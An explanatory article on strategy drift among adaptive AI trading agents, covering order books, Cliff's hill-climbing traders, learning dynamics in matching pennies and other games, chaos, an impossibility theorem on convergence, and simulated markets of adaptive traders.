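# Strategy drift among adaptive AI agents in shared markets

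## What adaptive trading agents are and what it means for a strategy to drift

An adaptive trading agent is a program that buys, sells or sets prices in a market and adjusts how it does so based on the results of its earlier actions. Its strategy is the rule it uses to turn observations, such as recent prices and waiting orders, into its own orders or prices. When several agents share a market, each makes money by trading with or against the others, so when one changes its strategy, it affects what the others can earn and what they learn next. Strategy drift is a lasting change in an agent's strategy that results from this process without anyone instructing the agent to change. For example, a firm may test an agent in January, leave its code alone, and find in June that it behaves differently.

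It is hard to establish how common adaptive trading agents are in real markets. In 2023 the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, studied four major proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money) and found that 80 to 100 per cent of their algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments relied on machine-learning models. Firms may have trained some of those models once and not updated them since, so the figure does not show how many agents keep learning. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes market makers that use self-learning models to forecast short-term price movements. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body of wholesale-market firms, reports that most current AI is used in components of this kind, within larger systems that people supervise. It also reports that more autonomous and adaptive set-ups do not yet appear in market-facing use.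 FMSB based these findings on discussions with its own members rather than an audit.

### An order book and one trade

Most large exchanges run a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers may post or accept prices at any moment. A buyer posts a bid, a seller posts an ask, and the exchange keeps the offers that have not yet found a partner in a limit order book. Suppose the book holds two bids and two asks, each for one unit, with prices in dollars:

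| Bids | Asks |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 |

The best bid is 6 and the best ask is 7, so the spread, the gap between them, is 1. Nothing trades, because no buyer in the book offers as much as any seller wants. Each trader also has a private limit price, which is the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may accept. Cliff (2022), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, uses a similar case to show what happens when a buyer with a limit of 10 arrives and quotes 10. The quote crosses the spread, so the exchange matches the buyer with the seller who asked for 7, and they trade at 7. The buyer's profit is 3, the limit price less the price paid. If the seller's limit was 5, the seller's profit is 2.

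With the ask at 7 gone, the best ask is 9 and the spread has grown from 1 to 3, although no trader has changed strategy. Spreads matter most to a market maker, a trader that keeps both a bid and an ask in the book. It aims to buy from one customer at the lower price and sell to another at the higher price. A wider spread earns it more on each pair of trades but attracts fewer trades.

### The learning loop

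A trading strategy can stay fixed while the prices it quotes vary. Cliff starts from such a trader, which the economists Gode and Sunder introduced in 1993 and which has no intelligence. It picks each quote at random, with every price in its range equally likely. A buyer's range runs from the smallest possible price to its limit, and a seller's runs from its limit to the highest price the market allows.

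Cliff makes this trader adjustable by adding one number, between −1 and +1, that sets the agent's strategy by changing how likely it is to quote each price. At zero the trader behaves like Gode and Sunder's. At one end of the range it always quotes its limit price to get a deal done quickly. At the other end it holds out for more profit, improving on the best price in the book by the smallest step allowed.

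To make the trader adaptive, Cliff gives it several candidate values of the number. It trades with each value in turn for a minimum period and records the profit per second. It keeps the most profitable value and replaces the others with copies of it, each altered by a small random amount (with a standard deviation of 0.01). Then it repeats the process. Far more elaborate programs follow the same steps of acting, observing the profit and changing the strategy. Learning by trial and reward in this way is called reinforcement learning.

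What the loop climbs is a fitness landscape: the profit that the agent would earn from each possible strategy, given what all the others are doing. Cliff mapped one for a single adaptive seller in a market with 29 other sellers and 30 buyers, all of whom always quoted their limit prices. The highest point lay at about 0.8. He then started the seller at zero and let it run. Its strategy rose for roughly eight and a half simulated days of round-the-clock trading and afterwards fluctuated around 0.85, and in five runs the final values, averaged over twelve hours, lay between 0.86 and 0.93. This is convergence, the approach of a strategy to a value that then stops changing apart from small noise. (The landscape also had a lower peak near −1, where a seller that started at that end might have stopped.)

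### When the other traders run the same loop

Cliff's seller could find its most profitable strategy because the other 59 traders never changed theirs. If they run the loop too, each new value that one trader adopts changes how profitable each strategy is for everyone. This also makes strategies harder to score. An agent that tries one candidate on Monday and another on Tuesday has tested them in different markets, so some of the difference in profit comes from the change in the market.

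When two or more agents learn at the same time, each faces a non-stationary environment, meaning one whose statistical properties change over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "moving target problem" and holds that most results about a single learner no longer hold in this setting. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the same action in the same observed situation can bring different rewards on different occasions.

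An agent's expected profit is *J*(π, ρ), where π is its own strategy and ρ is the strategies of everyone else. When only one agent learns, π changes while ρ stays fixed. When several learn, ρ changes too, so *J* can change even for an agent that keeps the same π, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out. Part of the change in ρ is also a response to the agent itself, which distinguishes a market of learners from an environment that changes on its own. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. One player favours paper, so the other learns to play scissors more often. The first player then faces mostly scissors and changes its play, which undermines what the second has just learned, and the two may never settle into stable strategies.

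Designers choose how much a learning agent accounts for changes in the other learners. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms by this, from those that ignore the other learners and treat their changes as noise to those that model how the others reason. Cliff's trader is near the simple end because it doesn't model other traders.

### Strategy drift and what resembles it

Strategy drift is a lasting change in an agent's strategy, or in the strategy mix, that no one ordered and that comes from continued adaptation or selection. The strategy mix is the set of strategies in use in a market at a given time, with the share of traders or capital behind each. The mix can drift even when no agent changes its strategy, for instance because money leaves the losing strategies.

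Under this definition, drift is not necessarily a fault. Cliff's seller moved from zero to about 0.85 without instruction and earned more as a result. Other writers use similar terms more narrowly. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines agent drift as a progressive degradation in the behaviour of systems built on language models, which would exclude an agent that drifts towards higher profits at its customers' expense.

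Suppose a market maker's average quoted spread was 4 cents in January and is 7 cents in June. A risk manager would commonly ask whether the strategy has drifted or something else has happened.

Outside conditions may have changed while the strategy stayed fixed. The AFM explains that market makers can quote tighter spreads when they run less risk of trading against better-informed counterparties. By the same reasoning, an unchanged rule that widens the spread as that risk rises will quote 7 cents in a June when the risk is high. Engineers also use the word "drift" for changes in the data. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) uses "data drift" for a change in the distribution of the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in what a given input implies about the outcome. Only data drift could widen a fixed strategy's quotes. Under concept drift alone, the strategy would keep quoting the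 same spreads for the same inputs but would be wrong more often.

An agent's behavior may also change because its developer released a new version. That change is deliberate, so it isn't drift, but it can look the same from outside, particularly when the release came from a supplier and the trading firm did not record it. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI agents, treats a supplier's new model as grounds for suspending the agent and building a new baseline, because comparisons with the old one are no longer meaningful.

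Random variation is the easiest explanation to test. A fixed strategy with a random element can quote 3 cents one minute and 6 the next, but if conditions are stable, its average over thousands of quotes should change little from month to month. A 3-cent rise in that average would need another cause.

The agent's strategy would drift in the strict sense if it kept trying spreads slightly wider and slightly narrower than its current one, and the wider ones kept earning more. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which this could happen. Two large dealers in corporate bonds each deploy a reinforcement-learning agent that adjusts its own spreads, order sizes and quotes with limited human input.

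The firm can separate most of these explanations if it saved a copy of the January agent. It can run the January and June agents many times on the same recorded market data and compare their spreads. If the spreads match, the strategy has not changed and the cause is outside the agent. If the June agent quotes wider, the strategy has changed, and a record of releases should show whether a person changed it. The AFM asks firms to document model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective and human interventions.

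The test leaves two complications. The first is that outside conditions can cause drift as well as imitate it. An agent may learn to quote wide during a turbulent spring and keep doing so after calm returns, when a fixed strategy would have narrowed its spread again. The AFM warns of something similar when it says that the actions of self-learning algorithms may drift through changes in the data, or through feedback from the market, while the code stays the same. A change caused by scheduled retraining also counts as drift, in so far as someone ordered the retraining but not the wider spread. The second complication is that one market maker's "outside conditions" include its rivals. If they have all learned to quote wider and the market maker follows them by a fixed rule, the strategy mix has drifted even though the market maker's own strategy has not.

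### How a deployed AI system can change

The hill-climbing seller adjusts only one number, while experience can change an agent built on a large language model in several places. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI systems by where these changes occur. It defines a continual learning system as one whose behaviour keeps adapting after deployment through at least one of the routes below the top row.

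| Level | What experience can change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change |
| In-context | The text in the current session's context window, which the model reads before each answer | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | An external store of notes, files or records that the system writes and later consults | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based | The weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model) or other parameters | Across sessions |

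A system can combine several of these. The scheme excludes new releases and one-off retraining by a user, in keeping with the distinction above between drift and a new version. Cliff's seller would be a small example of the parameter-based type.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all the levels with one expression, *p*(output | *z*, *x*), the probability distribution from which the system draws its output. Here *x* is the current input and *z* is the internal state, which is everything the system carries over from experience. For the market maker, turbulent trading changes *x*, a new release replaces the mechanism that computes *p*, and each quote is a random draw from *p*. Drift happens through changes in *z*, which keeps its original value in a frozen system.

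Since *z* includes stored notes as well as weights, an agent with fixed weights can still drift. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a system in which the model's weights never change, but an external memory collects the results of past work, such as whether a customer accepted a proposed solution. A trading agent's daily profit could serve as the same kind of signal. An agent can also learn bad lessons, as in an example from *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), where an agent finds a convoluted workaround for a simple software request and stores it as the way to do the job, which blocks any later improvement. In *Learning on the Job*, the accumulated memory carried over from one model to another, so if a firm installs a new model version and keeps the old memory, what the agent does next could be due to either one.

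A growing memory does not by itself mean that an agent has drifted. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's memory store can change, and its score on one task can even improve, without any durable change in its later behaviour. The market maker may fill its files with remarks about volatility and still quote exactly as before. In-context changes disappear when the session closes, so whether they count as lasting depends on the session's length. An agent that trades for weeks in one session has time to change its strategy substantially.

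Developers usually assess AI systems by snapshot evaluation, in which they test one version of a system at one time and assume the result will still hold later. This suits a frozen system because its internal state never changes, so the same input always produces the same distribution of outputs, whatever the date and whoever the user. A test with enough inputs and repetitions therefore gives a sample of how the system will keep responding to similar inputs. The internal state of a market maker with a memory does change, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want tests to follow behaviour over a sequence of experiences (trajectory evaluation). Even for a frozen trader, a snapshot result holds only for the quotes, because what they earn depends on what the other traders have learned since the test.

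## Why agents that learn from each other may never settle

Cliff's adaptive seller learned among traders who never changed. When both sides learn, their strategies may never settle. The smallest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The Matcher wins a dollar from the other player if the sides agree, and the Mismatcher wins a dollar if they differ. The game is zero-sum (whatever one player wins, the other loses). It has a single Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone), in which both show heads half the time. A market is far more complicated, and much of trading is not zero-sum, but matching pennies is simple enough that one can work out by hand exactly how two learners behave.

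### Two learners going round in circles

Let *x* be the Matcher's chance of showing heads and *y* the Mismatcher's. Heads wins the Matcher 2*y* − 1 dollars a round on average and tails wins 1 − 2*y*, so heads has an advantage of 4*y* − 2. For the Mismatcher, the advantage of heads is 2 − 4*x*. Suppose each chance grows in proportion to that advantage:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(4*y* − 2)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(2 − 4*x*)

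Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator equations, to describe how successful types spread through a population. Under these equations, if the Mismatcher shows heads too often, the Matcher starts to show heads more often. Heads then becomes a losing choice for the Mismatcher, who moves towards tails, and the Matcher follows.

The product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) shows whether the chase dies down. It is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 0.0625, and falls to zero when either player becomes certain to show one side. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) changes at a proportional rate of (1 − 2*x*)(4*y* − 2), which equals −2(1 − 2*x*)(1 − 2*y*). The factor *y*(1 − *y*) changes at a proportional rate of (1 − 2*y*)(2 − 4*x*), which equals +2(1 − 2*x*)(1 − 2*y*). These rates cancel, so the product never changes. Players who start at *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.5 have a product of 0.06, so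 they keep circling the equilibrium on the loop of points with that product and never settle.

### Learning in separate steps

Software updates its strategy at intervals rather than continuously. The usual discrete version of the replicator equations is the multiplicative weights update. A player keeps a weight for each move and plays each move with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, the player multiplies each weight by *e* raised to (step size × payoff). In matching pennies, this multiplies the odds of heads by *e* raised to (step size × payoff advantage of heads over tails).

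This example uses a step size of 0.5 and the same starting point. Since *y* is 0.5, heads and tails give the Matcher the same expected payoff, and *x* stays at 0.600. For the Mismatcher, the advantage of heads is 2 − 4(0.6) = −0.4, so the odds of heads fall from 1 to *e*^(−0.2) = 0.819, and *y* becomes 0.819/1.819 = 0.450. The product drops from 0.0600 to 0.0594. Repeating the calculation gives the following.

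| Step | *x* | *y* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.0600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.0594 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.0587 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.0578 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 0.0567 |
| 5 | 0.388 | 0.372 | 0.0555 |
| 6 | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.0540 |
| 14 | 0.845 | 0.530 | 0.0326 |

By step 14, play has gone around the loop about once. The Mismatcher is back to showing heads about half the time, but the Matcher now shows heads 84 per cent of the time instead of 60. At each step, the players move in a straight line in the direction the loop pointed when the step began. Because the loop curves inward, they land outside it, and play spirals outward. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it.

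The same behaviour occurs in other zero-sum games besides matching pennies. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove that the distance from equilibrium never shrinks in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every move some chance of being played. (In matching pennies, their measure of distance depends only on the product above.) They argue that the behaviour persists with different and even decreasing step sizes, related learning rules, and networks of more than two agents. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) shows that with any constant step size, the step-by-step rule heads for the boundary, where some moves have almost no chance of being played. Cheung notes that some researchers had expected it to behave like the continuous rule.

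The motion also becomes easy to miss near the boundary. With a step size of 0.5, one round can change the logarithm of a player's odds by at most 1, so a player whose odds have become extreme needs many rounds to bring them back. Each circuit takes longer than the last, with long spells in which both players barely change, followed by quick switches. Anyone who tested the pair during one of those spells would probably conclude that they had settled.

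### Four long-run outcomes

Strategies that keep adapting can end up in several kinds of motion, which can look alike in a short record.

| Outcome | What the strategies do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Approach certain values and stay there | A lone learner among traders who never change |
| Cycle | Pass through the same values in the same order, again and again | Matching pennies in continuous time |
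| Chaos | Never repeat, and run far apart from almost identical starts, with no random input | Some versions of rock-paper-scissors |
| Wandering caused by noise | Move because chance events keep pushing them | Players who learn from single coin tosses |

The noise in the last row can be large. Suppose both players are at equilibrium, but each learns from the coin the other showed instead of the other's underlying chances. If the Matcher shows heads once, the Mismatcher's chance of heads falls from 0.50 to 0.27 with the same step size of 0.5. Noise also stops play from repeating the loops of continuous time, because a nudge moves the players to a neighbouring loop and nothing pulls them back. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* describes how, in matching pennies, arbitrarily small noise can make play completely unpredictable and let it wander over the whole range of strategies.

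Cycles also appear when people play. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had people play the game repeatedly against randomly chosen partners. The population's choices cycled persistently, whereas equilibrium theory predicts random play.

Two numbers describe the state of matching pennies, one probability for each player. If the players adjust continuously, their path across this flat surface cannot cross itself, so it must end at a point, in a cycle, or in some combination of the two, which rules out chaos. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that this guarantee disappears in three or more dimensions. Rock-paper-scissors has four, because each player can vary two probabilities freely and the third is fixed by the total. The guarantee also fails when players move in jumps,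 since they can hop over their earlier path, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even with two moves each.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied players who use reinforcement learning to adjust how often they show rock, paper and scissors. In the zero-sum version, play can follow either a regular path or a chaotic one, depending only on where the players start. As in matching pennies, a conserved quantity prevents the motion from dying down. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), which discusses their work, adds that chaotic paths are so finely mixed with regular ones that nobody can predict which kind an arbitrary start will produce. The working paper by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, reports chaotic transients in the non-zero-sum version.

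*Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) examines a generalised rock-paper-scissors game. It reports that, with the classic payoffs, two players show no chaos but three players arranged in a ring do. Adding one participant can thus make the dynamics chaotic, even when the payoff rules stay the same.

### Averages that settle while play does not

Textbooks often say that learning in zero-sum games converges to equilibrium, but they mean that the average of play over time converges, which can happen even if play itself never settles. In continuous matching pennies, the logarithm of the Matcher's odds rises at the rate 4*y* − 2. The odds return to their starting value after a full circuit, so over that circuit 4*y* − 2 averages zero and *y* averages one half. The same argument works for *x*. Averages can also stay close to one half in the outward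 spiral. Over the first fourteen rounds, starting with step 0, *x* averages 0.496 and *y* averages 0.546, although *x* ranges from 0.30 to 0.79.

*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* objects to calling this convergence, because the moon's orbit is centred on the earth and nobody would say that the moon converges to the earth. The difference matters to anyone trading on a particular day. At step 10 the Mismatcher shows heads with probability 0.76, and an opponent who noticed could show heads every time and win about 52 cents a round, whatever the Mismatcher's average had been.

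Regret, a common score for learning agents, is the gap between what an agent earned and what the best single move would have earned against the same opponents. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) studies gradient descent, a rule that moves the strategy in the direction in which profit rises fastest. It proves that in two-by-two zero-sum games, regret per round shrinks towards zero while the strategies diverge from equilibrium. An agent could therefore pass a regret test every quarter even as its strategy swings more widely each time.

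The swings lower players' average payoffs in some games but not in others. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that in the chaotic zero-sum game that Sato and colleagues studied, each player still earns its equilibrium value on average over time. In the paper's own model, many agents with strongly aligned interests learn in fixed steps, and chaos leaves them worse off on average than at equilibrium because they keep failing to coordinate.

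### How common the problem is in larger games

Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors could be special cases. Galla and Farmer tested this in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011; journal version 2013) by drawing the payoffs of two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. Each player keeps a running score *Q* for every move. After each round, the player shrinks each old score by a fraction α and adds the average payoff the move would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*). If α is zero, the players forget nothing, and the rule is the multiplicative weights update with step size β.

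Some of these games settled, and others went into cycles or chaos. Players tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and they forgot quickly, but not when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. In the most complicated cases, a move could be extremely improbable for long periods (as low as one chance in 10^72) and then suddenly become frequent. Some runs followed a complicated path for a long time before abruptly settling at a fixed point.

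Forgetting can stabilise learning, as matching pennies shows. If both players shrink the logarithm of their old odds by a fifth each round (α = 0.2), with the step size still 0.5, they spiral inward instead of outward. Near the equilibrium, the spiral turns inward once α exceeds about 0.13. But forgetting also pulls players towards using every move equally, which is the equilibrium in matching pennies but usually isn't in other games. When Galla and Farmer's rule comes to rest, each move's score equals its payoff divided by α, so the chance of choosing it is proportional to *e* raised to (β/α × payoff). Players therefore still use inferior moves some of the time, and two trading agents could stop changing their strategies even though each has a better one available.

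Galla and Farmer thought high-dimensional chaos was likely in financial markets, where traders have a huge number of possible moves and learn over years. They also saw the players' payoffs alternate between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much like the clustered volatility of market prices. The resemblance is suggestive, but random payoff matrices contain no orders, prices or budgets, and many other mechanisms could produce such bursts. The evidence from people is also indirect. Learning rates fitted to experiments place human players in or near the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used games with few moves.

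Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of a game that would predict when learning players fail to settle. If two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move, they end either in a loop or at a resting pair, which is a pair of moves that are best replies to each other. The predictor is the number of moves each player uses in loops, divided by that number plus the number of resting pairs. A game with one resting pair and one loop in which each player uses two moves scores 2/3.

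In simulations of six learning rules on 1,000 random games, the score predicted how often each rule failed to converge, with a weighted R² above 0.75 in every case. Each game had 20 moves per player and was run from 100 starting points. Under one of the rules, players anticipated the opponent's next move, but this little foresight did not eliminate failures to converge. Loops become more common as games become more complicated and more competitive. When each player has 10 moves and the correlation between their payoffs is −0.7, only 2.7 per cent of games have no loop.

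This seems to clash with Galla and Farmer, who found that near-zero-sum games settle most easily. The difference is probably partly because alternating best replies can settle only on a single move for each player, whereas a forgetful learner can settle on a mixture of moves. Pangallo and colleagues did find that their score overstated non-convergence for reinforcement learning and for fictitious play (a rule by which each player responds to how often the opponent has made each move in the past). Competition makes players keep reacting to each other, but whether they eventually settle depends on how they learn.

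Markets have far more than two participants, which seems to make settling even less likely. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the random-game analysis and found that the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to zero as the number of players grows without limit. In their 2016 preprint, they add that competitive games with many players show cycles or chaos, while cooperative ones have many fixed points.

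It is unclear how far results from random games carry over to markets. In a random game, each player's move changes everyone else's payoffs arbitrarily. A small trader affects others mainly through the price, and hardly at all if its orders are small. Pangallo and colleagues raise a similar doubt with an example from ecology. In the 1970s Robert May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, yet many real ones have lasted a long time, so real ecosystems must differ from random ones in some way. Markets may also differ from random games, and simulations with actual trading rules are a better guide than random payoffs.

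### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Defenders of equilibrium can reply that these are failures of particular learning rules and that a better rule would get there. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no rule of a certain broad kind works for every game. The rule takes the players' current chances of making each move and determines what those chances will be later, either continuously or in steps. The theorem assumes three things about it:

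- It is deterministic and continuous, so the same start always leads to the same path, and a small change at the start makes only a small change at any given later time.
- It depends only on the current strategies and not on the history of play.
- It never moves players away from a Nash equilibrium once they are exactly at one.

Nothing else restricts the rule. The players may know each other's payoffs, and they need not even move towards higher profit.

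Here, a rule converges if some continuous quantity falls along every path outside the equilibria and stays constant across each connected set of equilibria, so that all paths lead towards equilibria. Milionis and colleagues describe a game with three moves per player for which no rule meeting the assumptions converges in this sense. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no hole in it. If every path led to the loop, the flow would continuously shrink a solid shape onto a ring. This is topologically impossible, just as a rubber sheet cannot be shrunk onto its own rim without tearing.

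The informal version of the result, that play must miss equilibrium from some starting points, is stronger than the formal one. Players in this game could pick one equilibrium in advance and always head straight for it, stopping only if they meet another on the way. Left alone, they would always end at an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues note that this rule still fails their test, because some paths lead away from one equilibrium on the loop to another. Players could therefore stay at one equilibrium until a slight disturbance sent them to a different one. For anyone worried about drift, that is almost as bad as a cycle, and testing the players before the disturbance would not reveal it.

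The theorem still allows convergence in some games. Games with a continuous loop of equilibria are exceptional, and a small change in the payoffs usually breaks the loop into isolated points. For every game without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that does converge, but it has to compute an equilibrium first, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not remove the obstacle, because convergence then fails across a whole region of similar games, provided that the rule stands still at every approximate equilibrium. In their 2022 preprint, the permitted error is up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

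The theorem does not apply to learning rules that use chance, such as Cliff's trader, which alters its strategy by random amounts. Even players who jump to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long. The theorem covers rules with memory only under extra assumptions. It removes the general assurance that players who keep learning will eventually reach equilibrium, but it does not prove that markets must be unstable.

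### Games and learning rules that do settle

In some games, play settles under ordinary learning. Pangallo and colleagues cite very general proofs of convergence for several types of game without best-reply loops, although in their own simulations the absence of loops did not guarantee convergence. Games in which all the players share one payoff are an easy case, because any change that helps one player helps them all.

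In zero-sum games, a small change to the learning rule can be enough to make play settle. An optimistic learner counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before, which in effect assumes that the recent change will continue. In matching pennies, with the same start and step size as before, ten optimistic steps bring *x* to 0.518 and *y* to 0.483, compared with 0.444 and 0.759 under the ordinary rule. Milionis and colleagues list optimistic methods among several that have been proven to converge in zero-sum games. However, both players must use the method in this example, and competing firms have no obvious reason to agree on one.

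Mistakes can also help agents settle. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) added errors to several models of learning and found that the errors sometimes suppress chaos and lead play to the equilibrium, though in other cases the same equations still produce cycles and chaos. *Coupled Replicator Equations* shows that when agents' memories decay, the chaos that Sato and colleagues found without such decay gives way to a range of behaviours, including cycles and a different kind of chaos. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding noise or forgetting will stabilise a group of agents, and would have to test the particular combination.

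### Whether reasoning agents would do better

All the learners so far are short-sighted because they react to payoffs or to the opponent's current habits without trying to infer the rule the opponent is following. A language model can at least be prompted to infer it. Kang (2026) argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that this makes a decisive difference. Kang acknowledges that tests of standard language models have given mixed results, with many failing to play equilibrium strategies, and sets out conditions under which reasoning agents play them without special training.

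The agent in Kang's argument starts with a list of strategies its opponents might be using. After each round, it updates the probability of each strategy, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and plays the best response to it. As evidence accumulates, the agent almost always draws the true strategy or one that calls for the same response. Play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays close.

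Kang addresses the objection that an opponent who is also learning is a moving target. In Kang's account, an agent learns the opponent's whole plan for responding to any history, and that plan can include how the opponent learns. The plan can stay fixed while the opponent's actions change every round, so actions can keep changing even in equilibrium in this sense. In one of Kang's examples, two sellers take turns running promotions, and prices alternate although neither seller's strategy changes.

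The proof and the earlier results do not conflict, because they cover different games. Kang requires that at least one player could commit to a single move, let the others make their best replies, and still earn at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Kang notes that this excludes rock-paper-scissors. It also excludes matching pennies, since either player would lose every round after committing to heads. Any part of trading where being predictable loses a trader money, such as hiding a large order from faster traders, somewhat resembles these games.

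The other assumptions also fit a busy market badly. Kang's agents belong to a fixed group, see every action and know who took it, and their lists of possibilities include the truth from the start. Traders on an exchange come and go, and many exchanges do not reveal who placed an order. In a market like Cliff's, with 59 other traders who might each use one of ten strategies, the list would also have to cover 10^59 combinations. An extension of the proof lets agents learn their own payoffs from noisy private results, which is closer to trading, but they must still see one another's actions.

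A fixed plan is perhaps the hardest requirement to meet. If a firm replaces its model or a person changes a limit, the old plan ends and the other agents have to start learning again. The theorem could still describe the periods between such changes if they were long enough, but it guarantees only that play gets close to equilibrium after some finite time, with no upper bound on that time.

Kang's experiments are much simpler than this setting. They use two copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five simple games that include the prisoner's dilemma and the promotion game. Kang ran each set-up 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time, and reports that the results match the theory. The results make it plausible that a few identical reasoning agents can settle in a simple pricing game with public moves, but none of the games has an order book, a third player, or a change of participants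 halfway through.

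## Simulated markets in which every trader keeps adapting

Cliff simulated a continuous double auction with 30 buyers and 30 sellers for up to 1,500 simulated days. All 60 traders adapted their strategies with the same hill-climbing loop that his lone adaptive seller had used. No news reached the market and no traders joined or left, so any lasting change in the strategies had to come from the traders' own loops.

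### Strategies between patience and urgency

An adjustable number, *s*, sets each trader's strategy. Its range includes three fixed strategies that researchers had already used in simulations: Shaver at −1, Gode and Sunder's random trader at 0, and Giveaway at +1. In Cliff's experiments, every buyer can pay up to 100 and every seller can accept as little as 60. Suppose the best bid is 70, the best ask is 85, and a new seller arrives.

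| *s* | Fixed strategy | The seller's quote | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Giveaway | 60, its limit price | It sells at once to the buyer bidding 70 and makes 10 |
| 0 | Random | Any price from 60 up to its guess at the highest price the market will bear | It sells at once if the quote is 70 or less, and otherwise waits |
| −1 | Shaver | 84, one step below the best ask | It waits, and makes 24 if a buyer accepts |

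Values in between give mixtures. For a buyer with *s* between 0 and 1, the chance of quoting a price depends on its position *x* in the buyer's range, where *x* is 0 at the lowest price and 1 at the limit price. The chance is proportional to

(*e*^(*cx*) − 1)/(*e*^*c* − 1), with *c* = 4 tan(π(*s* + ½))

Close to *s* = 0, *c* is a large negative number and all prices are almost equally likely. At *s* = 0.5, *c* is zero and the probability of a price rises linearly as it approaches the buyer's limit. Close to *s* = 1, *c* is large and positive, and the buyer nearly always quotes its limit. Cliff keeps *c* between −100 and 100. A buyer with a range from 1 to 100 would quote about 50 on average at *s* = 0, 67 at 0.5, 79 at 0.75 and 100 at 1. Sellers use the mirror image. When *s* is below zero, prices that would earn the trader more become more likely, and the range narrows towards Shaver's one-step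 improvement.

In each round of the learning loop, a trader tries its candidate values of *s*, keeps the most profitable one and replaces the rest with copies of it, altered by random mutations with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the profits of the best two values differ by less than a small threshold, the trader picks one of them at random. Cliff wanted the simplest adaptive trader that would work, and points out that there are many better ways to adapt.

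### From one adaptive trader to sixty

The lone seller that settled near 0.85 was trading with Giveaway traders. Cliff also mapped the seller's profits among Shavers and among random traders. In all three markets, the most profitable strategies were at the urgent end, and profits had a second, lower peak at or near −1.

In *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races*, Alexandrov, Cliff and Figuero (2021) let one buyer and one seller adapt while every other trader kept a randomly chosen strategy. The two learners used a two-value version of the loop. Each made a fixed number of trades with its current strategy value, then the same number with a value altered by up to 0.05, and adopted the altered value if it earned more. With only two adaptive traders, the state of learning can be shown on a two-dimensional phase plot, with the buyer's *s* on one axis and the seller's on the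 other. An arrow at each grid point shows which way the pair tends to move.

The arrows lead to a single attractor, a state that the pair moves towards and then stays near. At the attractor, the buyer is patient, at about −0.75, and the seller is urgent, at about +0.75. On a plateau around the middle of the map, the pair drifts at random until it happens to leave, and then it heads for the attractor. This market therefore settles, but it may take a while. The arrows are all the same length, so the plot shows the direction of movement but not its speed or how much chance affects it.

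When all 60 traders adapted and started at *s* = 0, Cliff again saw their strategies settle. The sellers' *s* values rose to around 0.7 over about 12 days, then stayed spread between roughly 0.55 and 0.85 for the rest of the 30-day run. Individual sellers moved up and down within that band, but the distribution hardly changed, and repeat runs looked much the same.

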